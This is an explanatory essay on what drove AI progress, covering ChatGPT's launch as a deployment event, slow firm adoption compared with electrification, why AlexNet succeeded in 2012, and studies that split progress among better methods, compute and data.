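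In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, previewed Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It used Codex, a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on code. More than 1.2 million developers tried the preview before GitHub began charging \$10 a month in June 2022. A product built on a language model was thus popular with programmers well before the general public took an interest in language models.

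InstructGPT became the default model in OpenAI's interface in January 2022. On 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives an estimate of 100 million users in January 2023. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* cites two people with knowledge of the figures who put the number at more than 30 million two months after release. Even the lower number would make ChatGPT one of the fastest-growing software products up to that time.

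Some people describe ChatGPT as a deployment event rather than a technical advance. Their argument has four premises:

1. Public use of language models rose abruptly after 30 November 2022.
2. A model of comparable ability had already been available for months.
3. The launch made access free and simple for people who don't write software.
4. Nothing else that changed at the time could have produced such a rise.

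User estimates leave no doubt that use rose abruptly, and access clearly became cheaper and more convenient. If the earlier models were also comparable and nothing besides access changed, then easier access caused the rise, but both of those points are disputed.

OpenAI's own account supports the claim that ChatGPT was comparable to earlier models. The company says it made ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022, and developers had been able to use models from that series since March. Members of the ChatGPT team later said it scored about the same as its predecessors on standard benchmarks. But these benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and are a poor measure of whether a model follows a conversation or understands what the user wants.

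One objection is that training on human feedback, which improved exactly those qualities, was an algorithmic advance. It fits the definition well, because it made models more useful for very little extra compute. OpenAI reported that the reinforcement-learning stage for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3.

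The full training method, which includes reinforcement learning against a reward model, and the free web page reached the public almost together, so their dates can't show which mattered more. Defenders of the deployment argument can reply that InstructGPT came out ten months before the surge. But according to OpenAI's later index of its models, the instruction-following models it offered in early 2022 had been trained to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated answers. OpenAI first offered, through its interface, a model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT.

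Another objection is that the underlying model had improved. Khaleej Times describes ChatGPT's model as two years old, which would be true of GPT-3 but not of GPT-3.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3.5 took about eight times as much compute to train as GPT-3, so ChatGPT was much more than GPT-3 with a chat window. But the improvement doesn't help explain the timing within 2022, because developers already had access to the GPT-3.5 series.

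Meta's experience suggests that putting a large language model on a free web page was not enough to match ChatGPT's success. In August 2022 Meta released BlenderBot 3, a free public chatbot with as many parameters as GPT-3. Khaleej Times reports that BlenderBot flopped and that Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days in November. The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect, since BlenderBot was available only in the United States and its base model was weaker than GPT-3.5.

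ChatGPT was free to use, but OpenAI had to pay for the computing behind every answer. Khaleej Times describes frequent outages when ChatGPT ran out of processing power. A laboratory without a backer like Microsoft might have had to charge for access or limit it to a small number of people.

The deployment argument is strongest in explaining why use rose in December 2022 rather than that spring. It is much weaker for the period since 2020, because the model and its training both improved over that period. Nobody offered the spring 2022 model to the public as a free chatbot, so there is no direct test of how much the last round of training added.

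### Why firms adopt slowly

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) is the best-known historical comparison. Edison's first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. They reached half roughly two decades later.

David attributes the delay to how factories used power. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its motion to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this usually meant building a new factory, and an old one that still made money was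 expensive to abandon. Cheaper electricity and a wave of new construction eventually made the change worthwhile. Productivity growth in manufacturing accelerated sharply in the 1920s, and David found that the spread of these smaller motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned the same idea into a theory of measurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, firms must also invest in training, new procedures and reorganised work. These are intangible assets, and official statistics mostly fail to count them. Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit a year, and moves five of them to redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. If the new procedures later raise output to 108 with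 the same 100 workers, measured productivity rises by about 14% from its low point. Leaving out smaller terms, the error is

$$\text{measured growth} - \text{true growth} \approx s_K g_K - s_I g_I,$$

where $g_I$ is the growth of intangible investment, $g_K$ is the growth of the stock of intangible assets it has built up, and $s_I$ and $s_K$ are their shares of output and income. Investment grows fastest at the start, when there is little stock to provide benefits, so measured growth is too low. Later the stock keeps growing while investment levels off, and measured growth becomes too high. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the intangibles linked to computer hardware and software would have made American productivity 15.9% higher than the official level by the end of 2017.

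So far, firms' experience with AI is consistent with this theory but doesn't test it well. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, summarises a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Firms at the bottom of a J-curve might report this, but so might firms whose AI tools were of little use. Better evidence comes from a 2025 study of American manufacturers by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which found that productivity fell at first after firms adopted AI and that earlier adopters later did better.

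In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat progress in methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. They expect adoption to take decades because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. They also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

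Adoption seemed to have stopped in late 2025, but later figures make a general stall unlikely. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* calculated from Census data that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, based on the old question about producing goods and services. Under the broader question, use by firms of all sizes grew by about two-fifths over the next eleven months, and Willison's average for firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Nobody can tell whether the old measure would also have recovered.

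Critics of the slow-diffusion view argue, more basically, that electrification is a poor guide. A factory owner needed motors, wiring and often a new building, whereas a worker with a computer can start using a chatbot the same day. Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, similarly argued in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. The Census supplement partly supports them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that used it in a business function, and that some of the workers' use happened without the firm formally adopting AI.

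The critics are probably right about how fast AI reaches firms. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept growing as they did between November 2025 and October 2026, the share of firms using it would rise from 5% to 50% in about six years. Electric motors took about two decades to make the same rise, but David measured their share of factory power, while the Census Bureau counts any firm that used AI even once in two weeks. In the Census supplement, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Allen reports that 41% of the American workforce used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% used it daily. The share of working hours spent using AI is closer to David's measure, and by that standard AI in 2024 had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1899.

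## The 2012 image-recognition result and which ingredient came last

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest after training on two gaming graphics cards that had cost about \$500 each at launch. Its basic design came from the 1980s, and contestants had much the same photographs to work with in 2010 and 2011. The four drivers are hard to separate in this case because the labelled photographs, which aren't one of the four, mattered at least as much as any of them.

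### The network and its margin of victory

AlexNet takes a colour photograph, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, and gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains that a GTX 580 card's 3 gigabytes of memory limited the size of the network. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore split it evenly between two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. At top speed, the two cards could have performed about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP in that time. The usual estimate for the run is $4.7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the cards averaged roughly a third of their top speed.

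The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose label was not among the five best guesses.

| Entry in 2012 | Top-5 error |
|---|---:|
| One AlexNet | 18.2% |
| Five AlexNets, predictions averaged | 16.4% |
| One similar network, first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs | 16.6% |
| Winning entry: the five AlexNets plus two trained on the larger set | 15.3% |
| Runner-up: several classifiers using hand-designed image features | 26.2% |

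A single network trained only on the contest's images led by 8 percentage points, which is less than the famous gap of 10.9 points but still a very large lead. The 2011 winner had an error of 25.8%, so the older methods had made no visible progress in a year.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues also tested some of the network's features on the 2010 contest images, where the best earlier method had an error of 25.7% and AlexNet 17.0%. Doubling the width of the convolutional layers, which used the second graphics card, lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Rescaling each unit's output by that of its neighbours also lowered it by 1.2 points, letting the network summarise overlapping patches of the image by 0.3, and averaging the predictions for ten crops of each photograph by 1.3. If their effects don't overlap, these refinements account for 4 of the 8.7 points between AlexNet and the earlier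 method. The rest came from more basic things, such as learning the image features from a very large number of examples.

### How ImageNet came about

Fei-Fei Li started the ImageNet project in 2007, when she took a job at Princeton. Her previous dataset, Caltech 101, had about 9,000 images, which she had checked herself over a few months. She wanted ImageNet to have a category for nearly every kind of object people encounter. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir.

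Li's team took about 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The team collected photographs for each category from search engines, using queries in several languages, and then needed people to confirm that each photograph matched its category. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, cut the time to about two years, with three people checking each image.

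*ImageNet* (Deng, 2009) described an early version of the dataset, with 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By April 2010 it had 14.2 million images. The first ImageNet contest, held that year, used a subset of 1,461,406 images in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares this with PASCAL VOC, the model for the ImageNet contest, which had 19,737 images in 20 categories. A 2008 collection called TinyImages was larger than ImageNet, with 80 million images, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and nobody had checked the labels, many of which were wrong.

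ImageNet doesn't count as compute, because people labelled the photographs. The formula for training compute includes data only when a model trains on it, and it counts a repeated image the same as a new one. Training AlexNet for about 5,500 passes through the PASCAL images would have taken as much compute as 90 passes through 1.2 million ImageNet images, but the network would mostly have memorised the PASCAL images.

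ImageNet was not an algorithmic idea either, because it changed the training data rather than the method. Its funding was not training capital, since Li's team was building a dataset, not a model, and her laboratory could barely afford it. Deployment contributed only if the term covers the web as a whole. Millions of people had posted photographs on sites such as Flickr, and Amazon had built a marketplace for small jobs, but neither was an AI product.

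### Testing each ingredient

The last ingredient of AlexNet can be defined as the one whose earlier arrival would have produced the result sooner. This is more useful than the common account, in which every ingredient existed earlier and only the combination was missing. That account is true of most inventions, so it doesn't explain why the result came in 2012.

| Ingredient | Available from | Time before the contest |
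|---|---|---:|
| Convolutional network trained by backpropagation | 1989 | 23 years |
| General-purpose programming of graphics chips | 2007 | 5 years |
| ImageNet, first public version | 2009 | 3 years |
| Rectified linear units in deep networks | 2010 | 2 years |
| GTX 580 graphics card | Late 2010 | Nearly 2 years |
| Dropout | July 2012 | Under 3 months |

**Architecture** fails the test, because convolutional networks had already existed for two decades, and inventing them even earlier would not have brought the 2012 result forward. Understanding AI compares AlexNet, which had eight layers and 60 million parameters, with a 1998 network by LeCun that had seven layers and 60,000 parameters.

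A small test network trained six times as fast with rectified linear units as with tanh units. If the same ratio held for AlexNet, its training run would have taken about a month with tanh. Experiments would have been very slow, but a team could still have completed one run.

Graphics chips made the work affordable for a university group. At the speed-ups of 10 to 60 times that Ciresan's team had reported, AlexNet's 11 card-days correspond to 110 to 660 days on an ordinary processor. A large company had enough processors for that, and in 2012 Google trained an even bigger network on about 1,000 ordinary machines. Suitable graphics chips existed before the GTX 580. In 2008 Nvidia sold a professional card, the Tesla C1060, with 4 gigabytes of memory and roughly half the GTX 580's speed. Faster chips in 2007 would probably not have helped, because there was no ImageNet to train on.

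**Labelled data** does much better on the test. In 2011 Hinton asked Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher who doubted neural networks, what would change his mind. Malik suggested PASCAL VOC, Hinton replied that it was too small, and Malik then recommended ImageNet. In a later epilogue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and his colleagues call Li's dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Their testimony is more persuasive than most because they are crediting someone else. Ciresan's networks also fit this explanation, since they won contests on narrower tasks that needed far fewer examples.

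ImageNet was public for three years before AlexNet won, and support vector machines won the contests of 2010 and 2011. If the dataset had been the only thing missing, a neural network should have won sooner. Part of the explanation is that hardly anyone tried; according to Understanding AI, Hinton's team was the first to enter a deep neural network.

**Dropout** is the other part. The paper that introduced it in July 2012 tested a network similar to AlexNet on the 2010 contest images, counting only the first guess. Its error was 48.6% without dropout and 42.4% with it, while the best published result by other methods was 45.7%. AlexNet later reached 37.5%. If AlexNet's further refinements had helped equally without dropout, its error would have been about 43.7%, a lead of 2 points over the older methods instead of 8. A neural network might still have won without dropout, but by a margin sceptics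 could easily have dismissed.

Dropout was the last ingredient to arrive, and inventing it a year earlier might have moved the decisive result to 2011. But researchers could have partly replaced it by averaging more networks or training first on the full 15 million images. On this evidence, data was the last ingredient they could not work around, because ImageNet had no substitute and took years to build. ImageNet also gave researchers a reason to build large image networks and find ways to stop them overfitting, so an earlier release might well have brought those methods forward too. Professional graphics cards were on sale in 2008, so with an earlier ImageNet the result could plausibly have come two or three years sooner.

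After 2012, progress on the contest no longer required a bigger dataset. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists winning errors of 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification track. Contestants trained on the same set of about 1.2 million images throughout. Better methods and more compute were enough to cut the error to about a seventh of that of the five averaged AlexNets.

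### Newer methods on older tasks

To estimate how much of that later progress came from methods alone, Hernandez and Brown trained a copy of AlexNet, which reached a top-5 error of 20.9%, and measured how much compute newer networks needed to match it. By 2019 the most efficient network, Google's EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

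A network can save compute by needing fewer passes through the images or fewer operations per pass, and the two savings multiply. Values below 1 mean that the newer network used more compute than AlexNet.

| Network | Saving in passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 11-fold | 0.38-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1, 2017 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
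| ShuffleNet v1, 2017 | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet did 2.6 times as much work per pass as AlexNet, but needed so few passes that it used less compute in total. EfficientNet needed only 4 passes, compared with AlexNet's 90. Hernandez and Brown attribute the gains to batch normalization, residual connections, sparser connections between units, automatic architecture search and a better match between the size of the network and the difficulty of the task. They didn't measure each contribution separately, but in one test, shrinking a ResNet to suit AlexNet's modest accuracy saved about half the compute.

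The 44-fold saving in compute partly reflects how long AlexNet trained. The copy of AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the saving to 30-fold. But the pace was similar for a harder target. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, fell 10-fold in about four years, halving every 17 months.

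Hernandez and Brown start their measurement with AlexNet, so they leave out the compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with earlier methods. They suspect that such gains may be 100-fold or more when a system first achieves something new. This is hard to check for AlexNet because it would mean scaling up the methods of 2011 until they matched it.

In 2022 the researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the digit reader that LeCun's team had trained in 1989, a convolutional network with 9,760 parameters. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, compared with three days on a workstation for the original. The 1989 images had apparently disappeared, so he made replacements by shrinking digits from MNIST. He then applied modern methods without making the network larger.

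| Version | Training images | Errors on about 2,000 test digits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| Modern methods | 7,291 | 32 |
| More data, original methods | 50,000 | 54 |
| Both | 50,000 | 24 |

Modern methods removed 61% of the errors. A new loss function improved the fit to the training images but not the test score. A newer optimizer, AdamW, reduced the number of errors to 72. Shifting the images by up to one pixel during training, which gives the network slightly different examples on each pass, reduced it to 43. Dropout with rectified linear units then reduced it to 32. Most of the improvement came from techniques that reduce overfitting and so get more out of a small dataset.

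The measured benefit of more data depends on the order of the changes. Adding images to the original network removed 28 errors, but adding them after the modern methods removed only 8, a reduction small enough to be partly chance. The results also don't isolate the effect of data or methods, because compute changed too. The modern version made 80 passes through the training data instead of 23, about 3.5 times the work, and the version with more data but original methods processed about 30 times as many images as the rebuilt 1989 network.

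Karpathy did not train a larger network, but he judged that further large gains would probably require one, along with a bigger computer than LeCun had. He also noted that techniques such as residual connections matter mainly in much larger models, so a researcher in 1989 would have gained little from them.

### Could AlexNet have come ten years earlier?

The 44-fold saving makes it possible to ask how much earlier someone with the methods of 2019 could have matched AlexNet. What follows is the author's arithmetic, not a published estimate. At the pre-2010 pace of one doubling every 21 months, a 44-fold saving is worth

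$$\log_2 44 \approx 5.5 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 5.5 \times 21 \text{ months} \approx 9.6 \text{ years}.$$

Counting back from September 2012 gives early 2003, so the methods of 2019 might have matched AlexNet on the compute of about 2002.

The claim holds up reasonably well for the hardware people could buy in 2002, but not for the compute of a typical research project that year. Dividing AlexNet's training compute by 44 gives about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. A fast desktop processor of late 2002 had a top speed of about $1.2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per second, and at a third of that speed it would have needed about a month to do this much computation. But AlexNet was one of the largest convolutional networks of its day, well above the old trend, so even a 44th of its training compute is within the range of notable networks from 2010 and 2011.

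Getting enough photographs would then have been the obstacle. In 2002 neither Flickr nor Mechanical Turk existed, and ImageNet was seven years away. Efficient methods would not necessarily have reduced the number of photographs required. EfficientNet cut the number of passes over each image 22-fold, but it still trained on all 1.2 million.

Several assumptions could shift the date. With the 30-fold saving, the same arithmetic gives early 2004. Sparse networks tend to use less of a chip's capacity, so a 44-fold cut in operations may reduce computing time by much less. The target was also the 20.9% error of one copied network, which is well above the winning entry's 15.3% but below the runner-up's 26.2%.

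The most serious problem is that researchers found these methods using compute that wasn't available until later. An automatic search that trained many candidate networks produced EfficientNet's design, and the 44-fold figure doesn't include the compute used in that search. Using ShuffleNet v2 instead, with its 25-fold reduction, moves the date to mid-2004. But people designed ShuffleNet by running experiments on modern graphics chips and using ImageNet to see which ideas worked. A researcher in 2002 would have needed the finished design, and discovering it probably took far more compute than the single training run it made more efficient.

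## How much of the progress each driver explains

In image classification, better methods and more compute contributed about equally to progress between 2012 and 2022, according to the main statistical study. A similar study of language models attributes 60% to 95% of progress to larger models and more data, and 5% to 40% to better methods. Both studies fit a formula to published models, and their estimates depend heavily on which models they compare and on the rule they use to divide gains that two drivers produced together.

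### Dividing a joint gain

Suppose extra compute alone would raise a program's test score by 10 points, and a new method alone would raise it by 5. Together they raise it by 30, because the method works best in large networks. Compute adds 10 of those points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, and the method adds the rest.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each driver's contribution over all the possible orders:

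$$\text{compute} = \frac{10 + 25}{2} = 17.5, \qquad \text{method} = \frac{5 + 20}{2} = 12.5.$$

The two shares add up to 30 points, but compute and the method would have added only a combined 15 if each had been used alone. The other 15 came from having both. The Shapley rule gives half of those to each driver by convention, and the test scores don't support an equal split over any other. Adding compute would gain 25 points for a laboratory that already had the method and 10 for one that didn't.

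The example also assumes that someone ran the program all four ways. Nobody trained a 2012 language model with the compute of 2021, so researchers use a fitted formula to predict how well it would have done. Any error in the formula carries over into the shares.

### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted their formula to roughly a hundred networks tested on ImageNet. It predicts the share of photographs that a network labels correctly with its first guess:

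$$P \approx \sigma(a_1 + a_2 t + a_3 \ln C) \times \sigma(b_1 + b_2 t + b_3 \ln D)$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $D$ the number of training images, both relative to AlexNet, and $t$ is the number of years since 2012. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Because the two curves multiply, a shortage of either compute or images holds accuracy down. The date is a proxy for better methods, so if a 2018 network beats a 2014 network with the same compute and images, the formula attributes the difference to four years of algorithmic progress.

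The table gives the Shapley shares for five of their eleven comparisons. ResNeXt-101 is a 2016 variant of ResNet, and BiT-L and ViT-e are Google networks from 2019 and 2022 trained on far more images than ImageNet contains.

| Comparison | Better methods | More compute | More data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | none |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | none |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
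| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarises the study as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data, but a plain average of the eleven comparisons gives about 43%, 41% and 17%. Algorithms contributed most in the early years, when contestants all trained on the same 1.2 million photographs, and less once Google could add both images and compute.

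The spread between rows shows only how the answer changes with the pair of networks compared. Each row also has its own uncertainty, which the spread doesn't include. The same study's estimate of how fast methods improved gives a rough idea of how large that uncertainty is. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That means efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, with an interval of 1.4-fold to eightfold.

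Nine months is much shorter than the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found by retraining networks to match AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AlexNet's accuracy is too easy a target. Newer methods save little on an easy target because an old method can reach it with somewhat more compute, but an old method might never reach a hard one. They estimate a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60% correct first guesses, 5.4 months for 84%, and 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88%. An estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress therefore needs to specify a level of performance.

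They also suggest that their method picks up low-level software improvements that retraining misses. This is less convincing, because they estimated compute mainly by counting operations, which faster code does not reduce.

### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well a model predicts the next token in Wikipedia articles and in Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Their formula is the scaling law with a yearly efficiency term added to each part:

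$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-\alpha_y (Y - Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-\beta_y (Y - Y_0)}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how much the loss falls when a model has more parameters $N$ or more training tokens $D$. The new constants $\alpha_y$ and $\beta_y$ measure how much it falls with each year $Y$ if $N$ and $D$ stay the same. Ho and colleagues left out the irreducible loss $E$ because their data were too sparse to estimate it, and found that omitting it barely affected the result.

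Their central estimates are $\alpha = 0.068$, $\alpha_y = 0.004$, $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_y = 0.036$. With these values, doubling the training text lowers the second term by 2.7%, and waiting a year lowers it by 3.5%. A year of better methods is therefore worth more than a doubling of data. To express this as a growth rate, divide each yearly constant by its scaling constant. Compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the two rates add:

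$$\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha} + \frac{\beta_y}{\beta} = \frac{0.004}{0.068} + \frac{0.036}{0.040} \approx 0.06 + 0.90 = 0.96 \text{ per year}$$

Efficiency then doubles every $\ln 2 / 0.96 \approx 0.72$ years, or 8.7 months. The published figure is 8.4 months, the median over many resampled versions of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

In this calculation, nearly all of the progress comes from using data better, whereas for images, better use of compute explained more than three quarters of the gains from methods. This contrast may not be real, because neither $\alpha_y$ nor $\beta_y$ is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When a resampled dataset makes one larger, it makes the other smaller, and only their combined effect is reasonably stable. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that were best at predicting models left out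 of the fit give a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The Shapley shares for language vary as much as those for images. In the table, "RNN" is a small recurrent network and Gopher is a large DeepMind model.

| Comparison | Larger models | More data | Better methods |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 13% | 47% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-2 (2019) | 43% | 33% | 25% |
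| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 49% | 32% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79% | 0% | 21% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 49% | 46% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 56% | 31% | 13% |

The first two columns add up to the 60% to 95% that Ho and colleagues attribute to scaling. The comparable figure for images, which has to include data as well as compute, is about 55% according to Epoch AI's summary.

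The 21% in the fourth row is what two years of average progress would contribute between any two models of those sizes. It does not measure the value of the transformer, which Ho and colleagues had to estimate separately, because the formula uses only size, data and date. Two models published on the same day would get a methods share of zero, however different their designs. The transformer and GPT-2 in the sixth row appeared less than a year apart, and GPT-2 was far larger, so the methods share could hardly have been much more than 5%.

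Methods also account for a smaller share of progress in the later comparisons. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that this was because compute grew faster while methods improved at a roughly constant rate. The test for a change of pace is consistent with this, since it found no slowdown after the transformer. The falling share is therefore poor evidence that researchers were running out of ideas.

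### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues also extended the average rate over the whole period from 2014 to 2023. Better methods would then have raised efficiency about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Effective compute therefore grew 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute supplied

$$\frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln (2.2 \times 10^{10})} \approx 58\%$$

of that growth. This is well below the 81% that scaling receives between the 2012 network and GPT-3, because it is a share of the growth in effective compute, whereas the Shapley figures are shares of the improvement in prediction.

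Small errors in the rate compound into very large ones over a decade. A doubling time of 14.3 months, the slow end of the interval, gives about a 340-fold increase in ten years, while 4.5 months, the fast end, gives about a 100-million-fold increase.

Ho and colleagues themselves distrust the 22,000-fold figure. No pair of models in their data shows a saving that large, or even one of 10,000-fold. They say this is partly to be expected, since nobody in 2014 would have spent heavily on training an old-fashioned network to match a later one. But it means the total is an unchecked extrapolation. The figure also doesn't account for the dependence on scale reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, so it does not imply that someone could now train a tiny model to perform like a much larger one.

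### Whitfill's objection

The formula uses the date as its only measure of methods, so it treats all laboratories in a given year as equally skilled. In reality, some have better methods than others, and this may affect how much data they choose to train on. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that such choices can make the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high or too low.

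If the most skilled laboratories also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only data and attributes the whole gain to it. This overstates the effect of data, so fewer extra tokens appear to match a year of progress, and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If skilled laboratories instead use less data, because they can do well without it, the estimate is too high. Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the language study. With true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between skill and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The sizes of these errors depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

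Whitfill doesn't claim to know the direction of the bias, but he notes that experiments that vary the data while holding the method fixed have put $\beta$ at about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.040 in the language study. The rate of progress is $\beta_y/\beta$, so if the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the published rate is about nine times too high.

Dividing the growth rate by nine would cut the total gain by far more than a factor of nine, from 22,000-fold to the ninth root of 22,000, or about threefold. Such a small total is hard to believe. Hernandez and Brown measured a 61-fold reduction in the compute needed for translation in under three years, in a comparison that does not depend on $\beta$. Ho and colleagues also measured directly how much compute later models needed to match three well-known ones, and found halving times of about 6, 7 and 15 months, although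 from few models. They attribute their low $\beta$ to the sizes of the models in their data, most of which fall in a range where different scaling laws look alike. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass.

The objection still makes the estimate much less precise. Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, calls it potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He also gives a result for the study based on updated data, in which efficiency grew about threefold a year, with a wider 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but correcting it changed little.

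### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Next-token prediction is only a rough guide to what people want from a language model, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They could do this because many of the 179 models in their data had taken several of the same tests. On this scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

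$$\text{capability} = k \ln(\text{training compute}) + b,$$

where $k$ is the benefit of compute and $b$ the quality of the methods.

To find $k$, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Each generation used one training recipe, so differences in method could not masquerade as the effect of compute, which goes some way towards meeting Whitfill's objection. The average was $k = 0.168$. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

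$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year. The result depends heavily on which Llama generation supplies $k$. The first gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. If one follows the models with the best methods for their time, whether or not they were the most capable, the central estimate rises to 9.

These figures also suggest that better methods explain a larger share of progress in recent years. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have added about 0.3, or slightly more than half. The range for methods, 0.1 to 0.5 units, puts their share anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. The central estimate is well above the 5% to 40% in the earlier language study. Part of the difference may be real, because the newer data include reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.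 But training aimed at the tested skills also raises benchmark scores, and it mostly doesn't improve next-token prediction.

| Study | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022 | Image classification | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Next-token prediction | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025 | 38 benchmarks combined | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |

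According to Ho's review, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a threefold yearly gain, with an interval of 2 to 40. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. Its 60-fold figure is an average over those levels, using the author's subjective weights.

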